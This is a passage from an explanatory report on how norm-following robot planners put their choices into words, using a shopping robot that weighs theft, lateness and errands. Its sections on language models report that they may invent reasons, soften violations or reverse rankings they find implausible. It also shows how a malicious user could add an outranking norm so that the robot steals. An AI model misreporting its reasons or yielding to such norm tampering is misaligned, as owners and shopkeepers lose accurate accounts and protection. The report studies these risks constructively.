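But a precise figure can make the robot seem more certain than it is. In the checkout example, the robot would choose differently if the risk of an unpaid item at self-checkout were below 7% instead of 10%. Ruggeri and colleagues compared their learned probabilities with exact ones in the taxi simulation. For actions the taxi didn't choose, typical errors were below 3 percentage points, but the largest errors ranged from about 20 to 78 points, depending on the event. A contrastive explanation always relies on an estimate for an action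 the robot didn't take, which it has usually practiced less. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest adding confidence intervals in future work.

An explanation without numbers can hide how likely a violation was. "Self-checkout might have left something unpaid" is true whether the risk is 10% or one in a million, and that difference matters when the norms share a priority. Sukkerd and colleagues give the amounts first and then restate the trade-off in words.

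The shopping robot probably only needs to give a rough frequency for the norm that decided its choice: "The self-checkout machine misses about one item in ten, so I joined the queue, even though I was more likely to be late." If the robot has used the machine only a few times, it should say so, because the owner may know better how reliable the machine is.

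## Putting priorities and comparisons into words

When the owner asks why the watch is missing, the robot compares plans and produces formulas, penalties and lists of broken norms. Software then turns these into sentences, using either fixed rules and templates or a language model, and both methods can change the meaning. For example, if the robot says a theft would have "outweighed" the missing watch, it describes a different ranking from the one its planner used.

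### From a formula to a sentence

The 2019 system by Kasenberg and colleagues uses fixed rules. Its norm against theft differs slightly from T as written earlier, because it treats leaving as an action and names the object, o. The software converts the norm in five steps:

1. Replace the count of stolen objects with "every". This gives ∀o □ ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o)), where ∀o means "for every object o".
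2. Push the first negation outward, which gives ¬∃o ◇ (leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o)). "For every object, it is always false" has become "there is no object for which it is ever true", so a single "not" on the main verb can now express the prohibition.
3. Choose the main verb by sorting the facts in brackets. Facts without a negation come before negated ones. Within each group, actions come first, then states in progress ("am holding"), then completed ones ("have bought"). Here "leave the store" comes first.
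4. Attach the other facts. What else the robot is doing becomes a "while" clause, and facts about an object already in the sentence become a "which" clause. The result is "leave the store while holding o, which I have not bought".
5. Replace o with "any thing", drop "eventually", which English usually implies, and put the outer negation on the main verb.

The clause then goes into a template. If the owner asks about the robot's rules, the template adds "must", as in "I must not leave the store while holding anything which I have not bought." A literal translation of the same formula reads "always not leave the store and holding thing and not bought thing". Other templates put violations in the past tense and describe alternative trips with "would".

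Because of the sorting in step 3, the result depends on how the designer wrote the norm. This version of T uses the action "leave", while the earlier version used "leftStore", a completed state. Given the earlier version, the same rules would choose "holding" as the main verb and produce something like "I must not be holding anything which I have not bought while having left the store."

Negations are easy to get wrong. In one of the paper's literal translations, the robot says it could have made "For every thing, eventually leave the store and holding thing" false. That statement was already false of the actual trip, and the alternative would have made it true. The polished sentences can also be ambiguous. The system reports the missing watch as "I did not leave the store while holding the watch", which could mean that the robot is still in the store holding the watch. "I left without the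 watch" would be clearer.

Replacing a count with "every" loses information too. The original errand is to leave with as many items as possible, but the English version is "I must leave the store while holding everything". A robot breaks this rule whether it brings home only the glasses or nothing at all, so the sentence gives no reason to buy the glasses. Kasenberg and colleagues considered the phrase "as little as possible" for counts, but decided it would make the sentences needlessly complex.

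These rules handle only a single "always" or "eventually", like the software that turns English questions into formulas. They could not put D, "leave within two actions", into English, because it needs "next" and "or". *LexiCon* (2025), a set of test problems for planning under temporal constraints, translates its constraints into English with a recursive procedure, which can handle formulas inside formulas. But Kasenberg and colleagues doubt that every formula in their logic has a coherent English version.

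### "More important", "outweighed" and "just as good"

The 2019 template uses the phrase "would have broken more important rules" for every worse alternative. This is right if the alternative is theft. But if the owner asks, "Why did you buy anything?", the best alternative is to leave with nothing, which breaks G and W, whereas the actual trip broke only W. Both norms have priority 0 and weight 1, so they are equally important, and the alternative is worse only because it breaks one more norm.

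To choose the right words, the software has to check what decided the comparison:

| What decided it | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| A norm with higher priority | "Not stealing is more important than bringing the watch." |
| Weights at the same priority | "The risk of leaving with something unpaid outweighed the extra risk of being late." |
| The alternative breaks the same norms and others | "If I had left with nothing, you wouldn't have the glasses either." |
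| Nothing, because the costs are equal | "Buying the watch would have been just as good." |

"More important" describes a fixed ranking of norms, while "outweighed" describes how the amounts compared in one case. If the robot said that avoiding theft outweighed bringing the watch, the owner could reasonably infer that ten missing items would justify stealing one, which is a trade the planner would never make. The opposite mistake is to say at the checkout that paying is more important than punctuality. The owner would then expect the robot to accept any delay to avoid the slightest risk of an unpaid item, but in that example the robot would have used self-checkout if the risk had been below 7%.

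People use these words loosely, so a template writer may not notice the problem. *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans* (Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues, 2025) illustrates weights by saying that a cheaper plan may be "more important" than a shorter one. That is normal English, but for a robot with both priorities and weights, "more important" would suggest a priority.

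When two options are equally good, the 2019 system explains only that avoiding the purchase "would not have broken more important rules". This is true, but it would also be true if the alternative were better, and the owner must still guess that the norms about the glasses and the watch count equally. A cruder answer that the researchers wrote by hand for comparison begins "For no rule-related reason", which is more informative about the tie. The robot could combine the two: "Buying the watch would have been just as good, and my rules gave me no reason to choose one over the other."

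### Whether the robot considered the alternative

"I considered stealing the glasses and rejected it" is a claim about what the planner did before the robot acted. The claim may be false even if the comparison behind it is correct. For example, the 2019 system constructs the alternative trip only after someone asks about it.

The planner may still have evaluated the theft during the original search. Value iteration, one of the methods Kasenberg and colleagues suggest, estimates the value of every action in every state, so it would have evaluated walking out with unpaid glasses. A planner that explores only promising plans might never have evaluated that action. The robot should therefore say "considered" only if the alternative appears in a record of the original search. Langley's account of justified agency requires such a record.

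The phrase "I could have" avoids the problem because it describes what was possible, not what the planner did. The 2019 templates use this form. The template by Sukkerd and colleagues is riskier because it ends with the robot saying what it "decided" about an alternative, when the software looked for that alternative after choosing a policy. The difference matters to an owner who worries about theft, since a robot that considers stealing on every trip may seem less trustworthy than one that worked out the option because the owner asked.

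### Describing how two plans differ

An owner may also want to know how two plans differ in time, cost or steps. Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues present an algorithm for describing these differences using an ontology, a formal vocabulary of kinds of things and the relations between them. In their example, someone asks a robot for a drink, and it can bring tea in 6 tasks and 27 seconds or cola in 8 tasks and 59 seconds.

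The algorithm collects stored facts about both plans and drops the ones they share. It rewrites the rest so that each plan is the subject of its own facts, then groups facts that use the same relation and puts direct comparisons first. Finally, it joins each group into a sentence, using "while" for contrasts and "which" for details. The result begins, "'bringing tea' is better plan than and is cheaper plan than 'bringing cola'."

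Under the rules, one plan is better than another only if it is better on every quality. If one plan is cheaper and the other faster, the software ranks neither above the other, but it doesn't treat them as equivalent either. A robot using such rules needs different sentences for "neither is better overall" and "they are equally good".

Fixed rules still produce mistakes here. The algorithm matches facts by name, so it reports "T5-give object" in one plan and "T7-give object" in the other as a difference, although both actions hand over a drink. It also words "has a worse value than" as "has a higher value than", which is correct for costs but backwards for the chance of success, where a worse value is a lower one.

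The descriptions are also long. On 30 pairs of plans, the most detailed ones would take more than four minutes on average to listen to. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) therefore instructed a language model to make each description shorter and simpler without changing its meaning. Across 153 comparisons of runs of an inspection task, the average length at the most detailed level fell from 1,789 words to 132.

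It is less clear whether the rewrites kept the original meaning. The researchers measured this by comparing how often each word appeared in the two versions. This measure would not detect a reversed comparison, because "Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is cheaper than Plan X" contain the same words. In one published example, the first rewrite states that Plan X is typical and Plan Y is atypical. After a request for a shorter version, the new rewrite keeps the first point but omits the second. Another rewrite was 941 words long and harder to read than the original.

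### Language models around a planner

Fouilhé and colleagues use language models for more of the conversation but leave the computation to a planner and software that finds conflicts. Applied to the shopping robot, the parts of their system would work like this:

| Part | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question suggester | Offer one to three questions | "Why didn't you bring the watch?" |
| Question translator | Identify the type of question and the goal | Why-not, W |
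| Goal translator | Turn a new goal into temporal logic | "Leave within two actions" becomes D |
| Conflict software | Compute conflicts and corrections | W conflicts with T and G together |
| Explanation translator | Word the answer | "I couldn't have brought the watch without stealing or giving up the glasses." |

All of these parts except the conflict software are language models with separate instructions and histories. The goal translator runs only when the user mentions a goal that is new to the system. In the paper's example, it turns "never bring kids shopping" into □ ¬at(kid, store). The interface also shows users its interpretation of their question before giving the answer.

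The explanation translator receives both conflicts and corrections, so it can answer a "how" question after a "why" question. Its instructions limit it to this information. Follow-up questions can go straight to the translator without a new computation, and it then has to reason about the information as well as word the answer. In one example from its instructions, a user asks which of five conflicts would remain after dropping a goal. The conflict software guarantees the list of conflicts, but the model has to work out the answer from that list, so the answer is not guaranteed.

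The researchers switched off the goal translator in their user study and did not measure whether the worded answers were correct. Other work suggests that the translator could make mistakes. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) tested current models on turning informal goals for video game tests into PDDL, the standard language for planning problems. The models were highly accurate overall but made subtle errors. *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that models translating legal texts into logic added assumptions that weren't in the texts, such as that an obligation survives the end of a contract. If a robot added a condition to its owner's norm in this way, it would explain its behaviour using a rule that its owner hadn't given it.

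Fouilhé and colleagues justify this division of labour partly by arguing that language models cannot plan reliably, which is no longer a strong argument. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 new planning tasks, compared with 234 for the best conventional planner. A better argument is that an explanation has to describe the choice the robot's own planner made. A language model that solved the shopping problem again might also buy the glasses, but give a reason for preferring them even though the robot's planner had ranked the options equally.

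*An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (2026) notes growing support for this kind of division, in which language models handle the interaction and symbolic methods ensure correctness. *TRACE-cs* (Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2024) measured its benefits for university timetables. When a student asks why one course is in the plan and not another, a solver finds a minimal set of rules that determines the choice. Each rule has a short English label written in advance, and GPT-4.1 combines the labels into an answer.

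The researchers judged all of the system's explanations correct on 550 questions, compared with 54.1% of those GPT-4.1 wrote alone from the timetable and the rules. The model alone also used about twice as many words, often listing rules unrelated to the conflict. The comparison mostly measures reasoning, because only the model working alone had to find the reasons as well as word them. A newer model would probably score higher on its own. But the system's perfect score suggests that even this older model could word a correct reason without introducing errors.

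### Errors in templates and language models

Templates are quick, and the same result always produces the same sentence. But someone has to anticipate every kind of answer, and the sentences can be stiff. Language models can word norms that no template covers, summarise a long list of conflicts and adapt to the listener. Their mistakes are harder to spot because the sentences still sound natural.

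One such mistake is to invent a reason. The conflict between T, G and W contains no information about money, but a language model can draw on general knowledge of shops and might add that the robot couldn't afford both items, which happens to be true. For a conflict between G, W and D, the same remark would be wrong, because the obstacle is the limit of two actions. The software should supply the cause along with the conflict, so that the model doesn't have to infer it.

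Both templates and language models can leave out conditions. If a user of the system by Fouilhé and colleagues asks whether a goal is possible, the template answers "It is not possible" whenever achieving it would mean giving up a goal that the current plan satisfies. The shopping robot would give this answer about the watch, although it could have bought the watch by giving up the glasses. A language model that also receives the corrections can add "unless I leave the glasses", but it may omit this if the user asks for a shorter answer.

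Language models may also soften violations. The prompt for every language model in that system begins with instructions to help the user and "Be nice". A robot that left the store with glasses it had not bought might then report "a small problem at the checkout". With a template that inserts the broken norm, it would state the violation explicitly.

A model may even change a result that seems implausible. If someone had reprogrammed the robot to rank running errands above avoiding theft, the model might write that the robot puts honesty first, because most robots would. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) studies this problem for structured data in general. One version of its prompt instructs the model to treat every supplied fact as authoritative, even if it seems false. Its grading scheme distinguishes claims that the model invented, contradicted, reversed,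 negated or left out. A reversal is especially serious in a ranking of norms, since swapping two names turns "theft is worse than a missing watch" into its opposite.

A designer can limit these risks by having ordinary code write the sentences that state which norms the robot broke and how they rank. The language model can then add background and answer follow-up questions, and the code can check that those sentences appear unchanged in the final answer.

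## Letting users contest the robot's priorities

Suppose the robot explains that it came home without the watch because not stealing outranks bringing both items. The owner understands this but replies, "That norm shouldn't come first." The owner disputes the ranking, not the facts, so evidence such as a price tag or bank statement can't settle the disagreement. The robot now has to work out what it would do under the owner's ranking, and someone has to decide whether the owner may impose that ranking.

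Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish contesting a decision from recourse, which means changing one's circumstances to get a better decision. An owner who sends 30 euros more next time is using recourse, since they accept the robot's reasoning and change the budget. Someone who contests a decision thinks it may be wrong. They concentrate on contests that hold decision makers to their own norms, for example by showing a bank that it used the wrong salary. A bank committed to its norms then has a reason to concede. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside challenges to the norms themselves, which are harder to settle because the two sides may share no standard for judging them.

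### Changing norms in conversation

The 2019 dialogue system by Kasenberg and colleagues lets users change the robot's norms in English as well as ask about them. It recognises a few fixed forms:

| Purpose | Forms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Add a requirement | "You must", "you should", "you have to" | "You must leave the store while holding everything." |
| Add a prohibition | "You mustn't", "you shouldn't", "you can't" | "You must not leave the store." |
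| Remove a requirement | "You don't have to", "you can not" | "You don't have to leave the store while holding everything." |
| Remove a prohibition | "You may", "you can" | "You may leave the store." |
| Try out a change | "Suppose", "let's say" | "Suppose you didn't have to leave the store while holding everything." |
| Adopt a change after trying it | "Make it so" | "Make it so." |

The rest of the sentence has to fit the same narrow grammar as questions. Each fact in it can involve only one object, so the owner couldn't say "Never put the watch on top of the glasses." To remove a norm, the user has to state it exactly.

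"You can not leave the store" removes a requirement to leave, while "you can't leave the store" forbids leaving. Many people use the two interchangeably, so the robot should restate what it has understood before it changes anything.

When a user begins with "suppose", the robot plans again under the changed norms and answers questions about the new plan. In the published example, the user asks the robot to suppose it didn't have to leave with everything. It replies that it would have left the store and broken no rules. If the user then says "make it so", the robot adopts the changed norms but doesn't carry out the hypothetical plan.

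The system doesn't let users change a weight or move a norm up or down the ranking. Every new norm outranks the earlier ones, so an innocent remark can be dangerous. Suppose an owner, annoyed about the watch, says, "You must leave the store while holding everything." This restates the original errand, but the new norm would rank above T, so on the next trip the robot would buy one item and steal the other. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that a future system could show users what the robot would do with the new norm at different priorities and ask which is best. The owner would then see that the robot steals if the new norm ranks above T and buys a single item if it ranks below.

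The system also applies new norms retroactively. In one example, the user tells the robot after its trip that it must not leave the store. When the user asks which norms it broke, the robot lists this one, although the norm didn't exist when it left. This could mislead anyone trying to decide who was to blame. A robot should keep a dated record of its norms, judge each trip by those in force at the time, and say separately how the trip looks under the new ones.

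### Contesting a weight

At the checkout, an owner can dispute how much a norm counts without asking the robot to drop it. The robot gave an unpaid item a weight of 10 and joined the queue, at an expected cost of 1.3 compared with 1.6 for self-checkout. Suppose the owner says that an unpaid item should weigh only 5. The queue carries no risk of an unpaid item, so its cost stays at 1.3. The cost of self-checkout falls to

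5 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.4 = 1.1.

The robot should therefore report that its choice would change to self-checkout.

A weight of 5 may mean little to the owner, so the robot should also explain what the change means in practice. At a weight of 5, the robot treats one unpaid item as being as bad as two and a half late arrivals, compared with five at a weight of 10. It should add that it would leave self-checkout with something unpaid on about one trip in ten. Some owners would withdraw their objection after hearing this.

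As it does when looking for the break-even weight, the robot has to plan again instead of just recalculating the two totals. In the variant where it can save time by not checking the screen after each scan, careless scanning would total 5 × 0.15 + 1 × 0.15 = 0.9 at the owner's weight, less than the 1.1 for careful scanning. The robot would therefore scan carelessly and leave with something unpaid on 15% of trips, even if the owner had accepted only a 10% risk.

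Demoting a norm doesn't always change the robot's choice. Suppose that on the original shopping trip T had the same priority as G and W but a weight of 5. Stealing the watch would add a penalty of 5 to avoid a penalty of 1, so the robot would still come home with only one item. The robot should tell the owner that its choice would be the same, because the disagreement would then matter only for other errands.

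If a user says "It's not that serious" and means that the machine rarely misses an item, the robot should reconsider its estimate of the risk but keep the norm's weight the same.

### Defending one duty against another

An owner may also cite one of the robot's duties against another, as in "Why must you not steal, despite your duty to bring both items?" *Towards Deontic Explanations Through Dialogue*, by van Berkel and Straßer, gives formal rules for answering such questions. ("Deontic" means concerning obligations and permissions.) The rules are meant for people who ask about their own obligations, but a robot could use them to discuss its own.

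In their example, Billie ought to help her neighbours. If she goes, she ought to tell them she is coming, and if she doesn't go, she ought not to tell them. Billie isn't going. She asks why she must not tell them, despite her apparent duty to do so. The dialogue has four parts:

1. The explainer argues for the claim and answers every objection. Billie isn't going, and someone who isn't going ought not to say that she is.
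2. Billie argues for the other duty and shows that the two conflict. She ought to help, and those who help ought to tell.
3. The explainer defeats Billie's argument and answers every objection. The duty to help no longer applies, because she isn't going.
4. Billie may try to show that the explainer's answers contradict one another.

Once both sides have made every argument available to them, the dialogue has one of three results:

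| Result | Condition |
|---|---|
| Successful | The user shows that the duties conflict, and the explainer defends the claim, defeats the argument for the other duty and stays consistent |
| Semi-successful | The explainer defends the claim, but the user can't show that the duties conflict |
| Unsuccessful | Anything else, such as a claim the explainer can't defend |

Billie's dialogue is successful. If the shopping robot's owner asks why it must not steal, despite its duty to bring the watch, the dialogue can be semi-successful at best. Those two duties don't conflict, since the robot could have bought the watch, but its duty to bring both items does conflict with T.

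The robot would win an argument about that conflict under the more permissive of two versions of the rules, but not under the stricter one. The stricter version lets it rely only on norms that survive however the conflict is resolved, and none of T, G and W does, because any one of them could be given up to keep the other two. The more permissive version requires only a consistent position that the robot can defend, but it would also let a thieving robot successfully argue that it must bring both items despite its duty not to steal.

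Because the dialogues don't represent priorities among norms, they can't be used to tell the two robots apart. Van Berkel and Straßer list representing these priorities among the challenges for future work. The honest robot would need to cite T's rank and defend that rank if the owner attacked it.

### Understanding without agreement

A dialogue can also serve only to help the user understand the robot's position. *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) extends model reconciliation to such dialogues. The user can ask for a reason, the robot can support its claim, and either can refute the other. The dialogue ends when the user has no more questions or counterarguments and says "understand", which doesn't imply agreement. The robot doesn't need to know the user's beliefs beforehand, because the user's objections reveal where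 the two disagree.

Vasileiou and colleagues prove that every such dialogue ends and is successful. A dialogue is successful if, at its end, the robot's decision follows from what the user thinks the robot knows. To ensure this, the method adds the robot's arguments to the model of the user and removes whatever contradicts them. In the worked example, the user makes a final objection that the robot can't answer. Both sides say "understand", the method deletes a rule that the objection depended on, and the dialogue counts as a success.

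This is reasonable if the user only wants to know how the robot makes decisions. It can't show whether an objection to a priority is sound, because the robot's norms never change.

Vasileiou and colleagues tested the method on 97 people who had to find out why a household robot called Roomie was offline. One group read a single explanation, while the other could choose from four questions to ask. On a multiple-choice test, the first group averaged 0.30 correct answers out of four and the second averaged 2.60. In the second group, the 37 people who asked more than one question averaged 3.02, and the 11 who stopped after one averaged 1.18.

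The dialogue clearly gave people more information. But each test question had four options, so random guessing would have averaged 1. The single explanation seems to have led people towards wrong answers, and a better one might have closed much of the gap between the two.

### How a contest can end

Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* that explanations alone do not make a system contestable. People also need grounds for their objections and a way to discuss them with the system, and when an objection succeeds, the system must be able to change how it makes decisions.

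Leofante and colleagues distinguish between contesting an output, the reasoning behind it, and the whole model. An owner who says "You should have used self-checkout" is contesting an output and doesn't strictly need an explanation. An owner who says "You gave too much weight to the unpaid item on this trip" is contesting the reasoning, and can do so only after getting a faithful account of it. An owner who says "Theft should never come first" is contesting the model, and needs to know how the ranking affects the robot's choices in general.

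Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, describe an appeal as a dialogue between a beneficiary, whom the decision affects, and a representative, who is responsible for changes to the software. They take turns to argue, and may cite values, norms, factual errors, similar cases or counterexamples. Bare assertions are the weakest arguments, and those based on observed facts are the strongest. The appeal succeeds if the representative can't answer the beneficiary's last argument, and fails if the beneficiary can't answer the representative's. Either side may also dispute which argument is stronger, so a disagreement about priorities can lead to one about how to judge the arguments.

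When an owner contests the shopping robot's priorities, the owner may learn something, the robot's norms may change, or the disagreement may be recorded and sent to someone else. The robot should make clear which of these has happened.

An owner might learn that the robot would use self-checkout only if the weight on an unpaid item were below 7, and decide to leave it at 10. The robot shouldn't treat the end of the conversation as approval of its priorities, because the owner may have run out of patience.

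If the norms change, the robot should ask whether the change applies to one trip or to all later ones. It should still explain the old trip with the old weight. With the new weight of 5, it would find that self-checkout was better and could not explain why it had queued.

If the owner lacks the authority to change the norm, the robot can send the objection to whoever set the norm. A useful record would include the disputed norm, its current and proposed weights, the owner's reasons, and the plan the robot produces with the proposed weight. A single trip may not give a manufacturer enough evidence to judge a weight used in thousands of homes. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that justifying a model for a whole population can require very different information from what one person needs to understand a decision.

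Passing on an objection achieves nothing if nobody acts on it. According to *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), reviewers must be impartial and have access to the record, the provider must not control which cases they hear, and their decisions must visibly lead to remedies and policy changes. Without these conditions, people learn that appeals are just for show. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025), people affected by algorithmic decisions asked for help understanding and contesting them, and for a proper account of who is responsible. A robot could at least name whoever chose the weight and help the owner write the objection.

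### Who may change which norms

A robot that yielded to every objection would be unsafe, because anyone who spoke to it could give it permission to steal. Kasenberg and colleagues leave malicious users to future work, but suggest letting only trusted users remove norms and perhaps making some moral norms impossible to remove. These measures would not be enough in their own system, because a thief could leave T in place and add "You must leave the store while holding everything", which would outrank it. In a system with adjustable weights, reducing a norm's weight almost to zero would have much the same effect as removing it. Permissions therefore have to cover adding, ranking and weighting norms as well as removing them.

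A robot that never yielded would resist such tricks, but an owner could do nothing with its explanations except accept them. It would also keep every mistake its designers had made. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that because machines are sometimes wrong, people should be able to override some of their refusals:

| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
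| It would endanger the user | Yes |
| It would endanger the surroundings, including other people | No |
| It would endanger the machine | In an emergency |
| It would be unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| It would be inefficient | In an emergency |

To override a robot's refusal, the user must have the authority to do so and accept liability for the consequences. If the robot refused because of a norm, the user must also understand that the robot will violate that norm, and must contest the refusal in a structured dialogue.

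The proposal is inconsistent about danger to the user. In one example, a robot guide dog refuses to cross because a driver is running a red light. Slavkovik and colleagues first say that the owner should have no choice in such a case, but later let users override a refusal that protects only the user.

The treatment of illegal acts is harder to defend. An owner with the right authority could order the robot to steal by accepting liability. Yet Slavkovik and colleagues rule out overrides that endanger others partly because bystanders, such as workers near an industrial robot, cannot consent to the risk as an operator can. The same reasoning applies to theft, since the shopkeeper hasn't consented to it.

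It would be more consistent to ask who a change adversely affects. The owner can decide whether the watch matters more than the glasses, and usually how bad it is to be late, because these mostly affect the owner. The norm against blocking other customers protects strangers, so the manufacturer might let owners adjust its weight only within limits. The norm against unpaid items protects the shopkeeper, so the owner alone shouldn't be able to halve its weight. If the manufacturer set a minimum weight of 8, self-checkout would have a penalty of 1.4 and the robot would still queue. It should then tell the owner that the manufacturer set the limit and offer to pass on the objection.

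The owner doesn't need permission to ask what the robot would do at a weight of 5. The robot can answer any such hypothetical question and check the owner's authority only when the owner asks it to adopt the change.

### Effects on people's own norms

Even a robot that would never break a norm may weaken it by how it talks about it. *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (Jackson and Williams, 2019) studied this online with 58 American participants. They first rated how permissible it would be for a robot to knock over a computer, on a scale from 1 to 7, and how permissible the robot would think it was. Most considered knocking over the computer wrong.

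Half of the participants then watched a video in which a person asked the robot to inspect "the computer", when there were two. The other half saw the person ask it to knock over the computer. In both videos, the robot asked whether it should do this to the computer on the left or the one on the right. Participants then gave a second rating of knocking over a computer.

Compared with the first group, people who had heard the robot ask which computer to knock over shifted towards finding the act permissible by about one standard deviation, a large effect. Their ratings of the robot's view shifted by a similar amount. For both measures, the data were over 300 times more likely if the groups differed than if they did not (Bayes factors of 310 for people's own views and 331 for their ratings of the robot's view).

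Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the person's request alone might have caused the shift, because only one group heard a wrongful request. A later experiment, in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020), removed this difference. All 80 participants saw a person ask a robot to steal a cash box. Some saw the robot ask whether the person meant the green box or the red one. The others saw it refuse to steal either and say that stealing was forbidden.

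Participants who saw the refusal considered the theft less permissible (Bayes factor 18.7), so the robot's reply made a difference. But participants gave no ratings beforehand, so it is unclear whether the question weakened the norm or the refusal strengthened it.

The 2019 results also agreed with earlier experiments in which people read about such conversations, but all of these experiments come from the same research group. The two video studies measured opinions right after a short clip, and Jackson and Williams leave open whether the effect lasts or changes how people behave.

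In none of the conversations did a user contest the robot's priorities, but such a conversation could carry the same risk. Suppose the owner says, "Make that rule less important," and the robot asks, "The one about stealing or the one about being late?" The question implies that the robot is willing to make either rule less important.

In the 2020 paper, the robot avoids this by checking every interpretation of a request before it replies. If several interpretations are permissible, it asks only about those. If only one is permissible, it says what it assumed and acts on it. If none are, it refuses and explains why. The shopping robot could similarly ask only about norms the owner may change, which would exclude the one against theft. If only one such norm remained, it should confirm the change before making it, because a wrong guess would affect every later trip.

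"Suppose" questions may need similar care. When the owner asks what the robot would do if theft didn't matter, "I would have taken both items" is accurate but could make theft sound like an available option. The robot can add that it isn't allowed to make that change, and that the shopkeeper would have lost 110 euros.

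## Checking the explanation against the planner's computation

An owner who argues that the robot should give less weight to leaving with an unpaid item assumes that this weight affected its choice. If the robot joined the queue because a trolley blocked the way to self-checkout, changing the weight will achieve nothing. The explanation "I wanted to avoid leaving with something unpaid" sounds equally sensible in both cases, so someone has to compare it with the computation behind the choice to tell which one occurred.

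### Faithfulness and plausibility

Checking an explanation against the planner's computation tests whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects how the planner reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is whether the explanation convinces people. They credit earlier work for both terms and write about language-processing software, but the distinction also applies to planners. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation shows how the software reached it.

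Asking people to rate explanations measures only plausibility. People who need an explanation don't know how the software reached its decision, so they can't judge whether the explanation is faithful. Comparing the software's explanations with ones that people wrote has the same weakness. Most people would write that the shopping robot left the watch behind because stealing is wrong, but that explanation would be incorrect for the robot in the shop with locked cases, which could not have stolen anything.

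An explanation that helps users make better decisions isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine software that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the software works.

A planner with explicit norms seems to have an advantage here, because engineers can read its weights and priorities. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against taking such advantages for granted, and want researchers to test supposedly transparent systems as strictly as any others. They also propose measuring faithfulness by degree. Every explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find a case where it departs from the computation. It is more useful to know when an explanation is faithful enough to rely on.

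### What an explanation can be faithful to

"The computation behind the choice" covers several things, and each needs its own record:

| Faithful to | Example of a claim | Record to check |
|---|---|---|
| The stated norms | "An unpaid item has a weight of 10." | The norms, weights and priorities in force on that trip |
| The final comparison | "The queue had an expected cost of 1.3, and self-checkout 1.6." | The values the planner compared |
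| The search | "I considered paying by phone." | A log of the options the planner evaluated |
| The robot's movements | "I joined the queue because my plan said so." | A log of motor commands and what triggered them |

Suppose the robot has adopted the owner's weight of 5 for an unpaid item. Its planner chooses self-checkout, which has a cost of 1.1, over the queue, which has a cost of 1.3. On the way there, the collision-avoidance software steers the robot around a trolley and into the queue. When the owner asks why it queued, an explanation program that uses only the norms and costs will calculate that self-checkout was better. The robot will then apologise for choosing the queue, even though its planner chose self-checkout.

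Because the glasses and the watch tied, neither the norms nor the final comparison can explain why the robot bought the glasses, so the explanation has to take the search into account. An engineer can reverse the order in which the program lists the actions and run the planner again. If the robot now buys the watch, the order determined the choice, and "The glasses came first in my list" is a faithful explanation.

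Some methods use none of these records. Montese describes one for driverless cars that measures how often the car takes each action in each situation. It defines the car's intention towards a goal as the probability that the car will reach that goal. An explanation may then say that a car stopped because it had a high intention to avoid collisions. This summarises the car's behaviour without showing what its software computed. Montese notes that a high value can mean either that the agent favours the goal or that the goal is easy to reach. In the shop with locked cases, for example, the robot would appear strongly committed to paying. Montese is now trying to distinguish the two by also calculating the highest value the agent could reach if it chose every action to pursue that goal.

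### How faithful each technique is

Replanning with the question as an extra norm uses the robot's own planner, so the answer is faithful to the stated norms. It doesn't describe the original search, because the planner may construct the alternative only after someone asks. Kasenberg and colleagues present the result as evidence that the robot's behaviour satisfies its norms at least as well as any alternative that fits the question. That claim is about the plans, so it can be true however the planner found them, but the robot must replan with the same planner and norms it used on the trip. If the manufacturer has since updated either, the robot may explain an old choice using a planner or norms that didn't produce it, so it should save a copy of both with each trip.

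Facts about why a trip broke a norm are easier to verify. To check one of the sufficient reasons defined by Fionda and colleagues, a program holds the facts in that reason fixed, lets everything else in the record vary, and searches for a version of the record that satisfies the norm. If it finds one, the reason was not sufficient. If it finds none, the check proves that the robot broke the norm, but it doesn't show why the robot chose to.

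A conflict set may be wrong about the world if the planner's model is wrong. If a faulty card reader shows 80 euros when the robot has 120, {T, G, W} is a conflict set in the planner's model but not in the actual shop. The explanation "I had 80 euros" would then be faithful to the planner's computation but false. "I had 120 euros" would be true, but it would omit the figure that led to the choice. "My card reader showed 80 euros" is both faithful and true.

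If the planner calculates an exact expected cost for each norm and chooses by their sum, the list of costs is faithful to the final comparison. If designers instead train separate components afterwards to explain a single total, the list may not be faithful. Checking that the components add up to the total is necessary but not sufficient, because their errors can cancel. For self-checkout, the correct components are 1.0 for an unpaid item, 0.2 for lateness and 0.4 for blocking others. Learned components of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4 have the same total of 1.6, but they imply an 8% risk of an unpaid item and a 20% risk of lateness, when both risks are 10%.

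Simulating 1,000 trips through self-checkout would expose the error, because the robot would be late on about 100 of them, half as many as the learned part predicts.

Even a correct result can change when a separate language model words it, so a test of the calculation alone is not enough.

### Tests with pass conditions

Each of the following tests has a result that would show the explanation to be wrong:

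| Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| Remove the norm that the explanation cites, and plan again | The choice changes |
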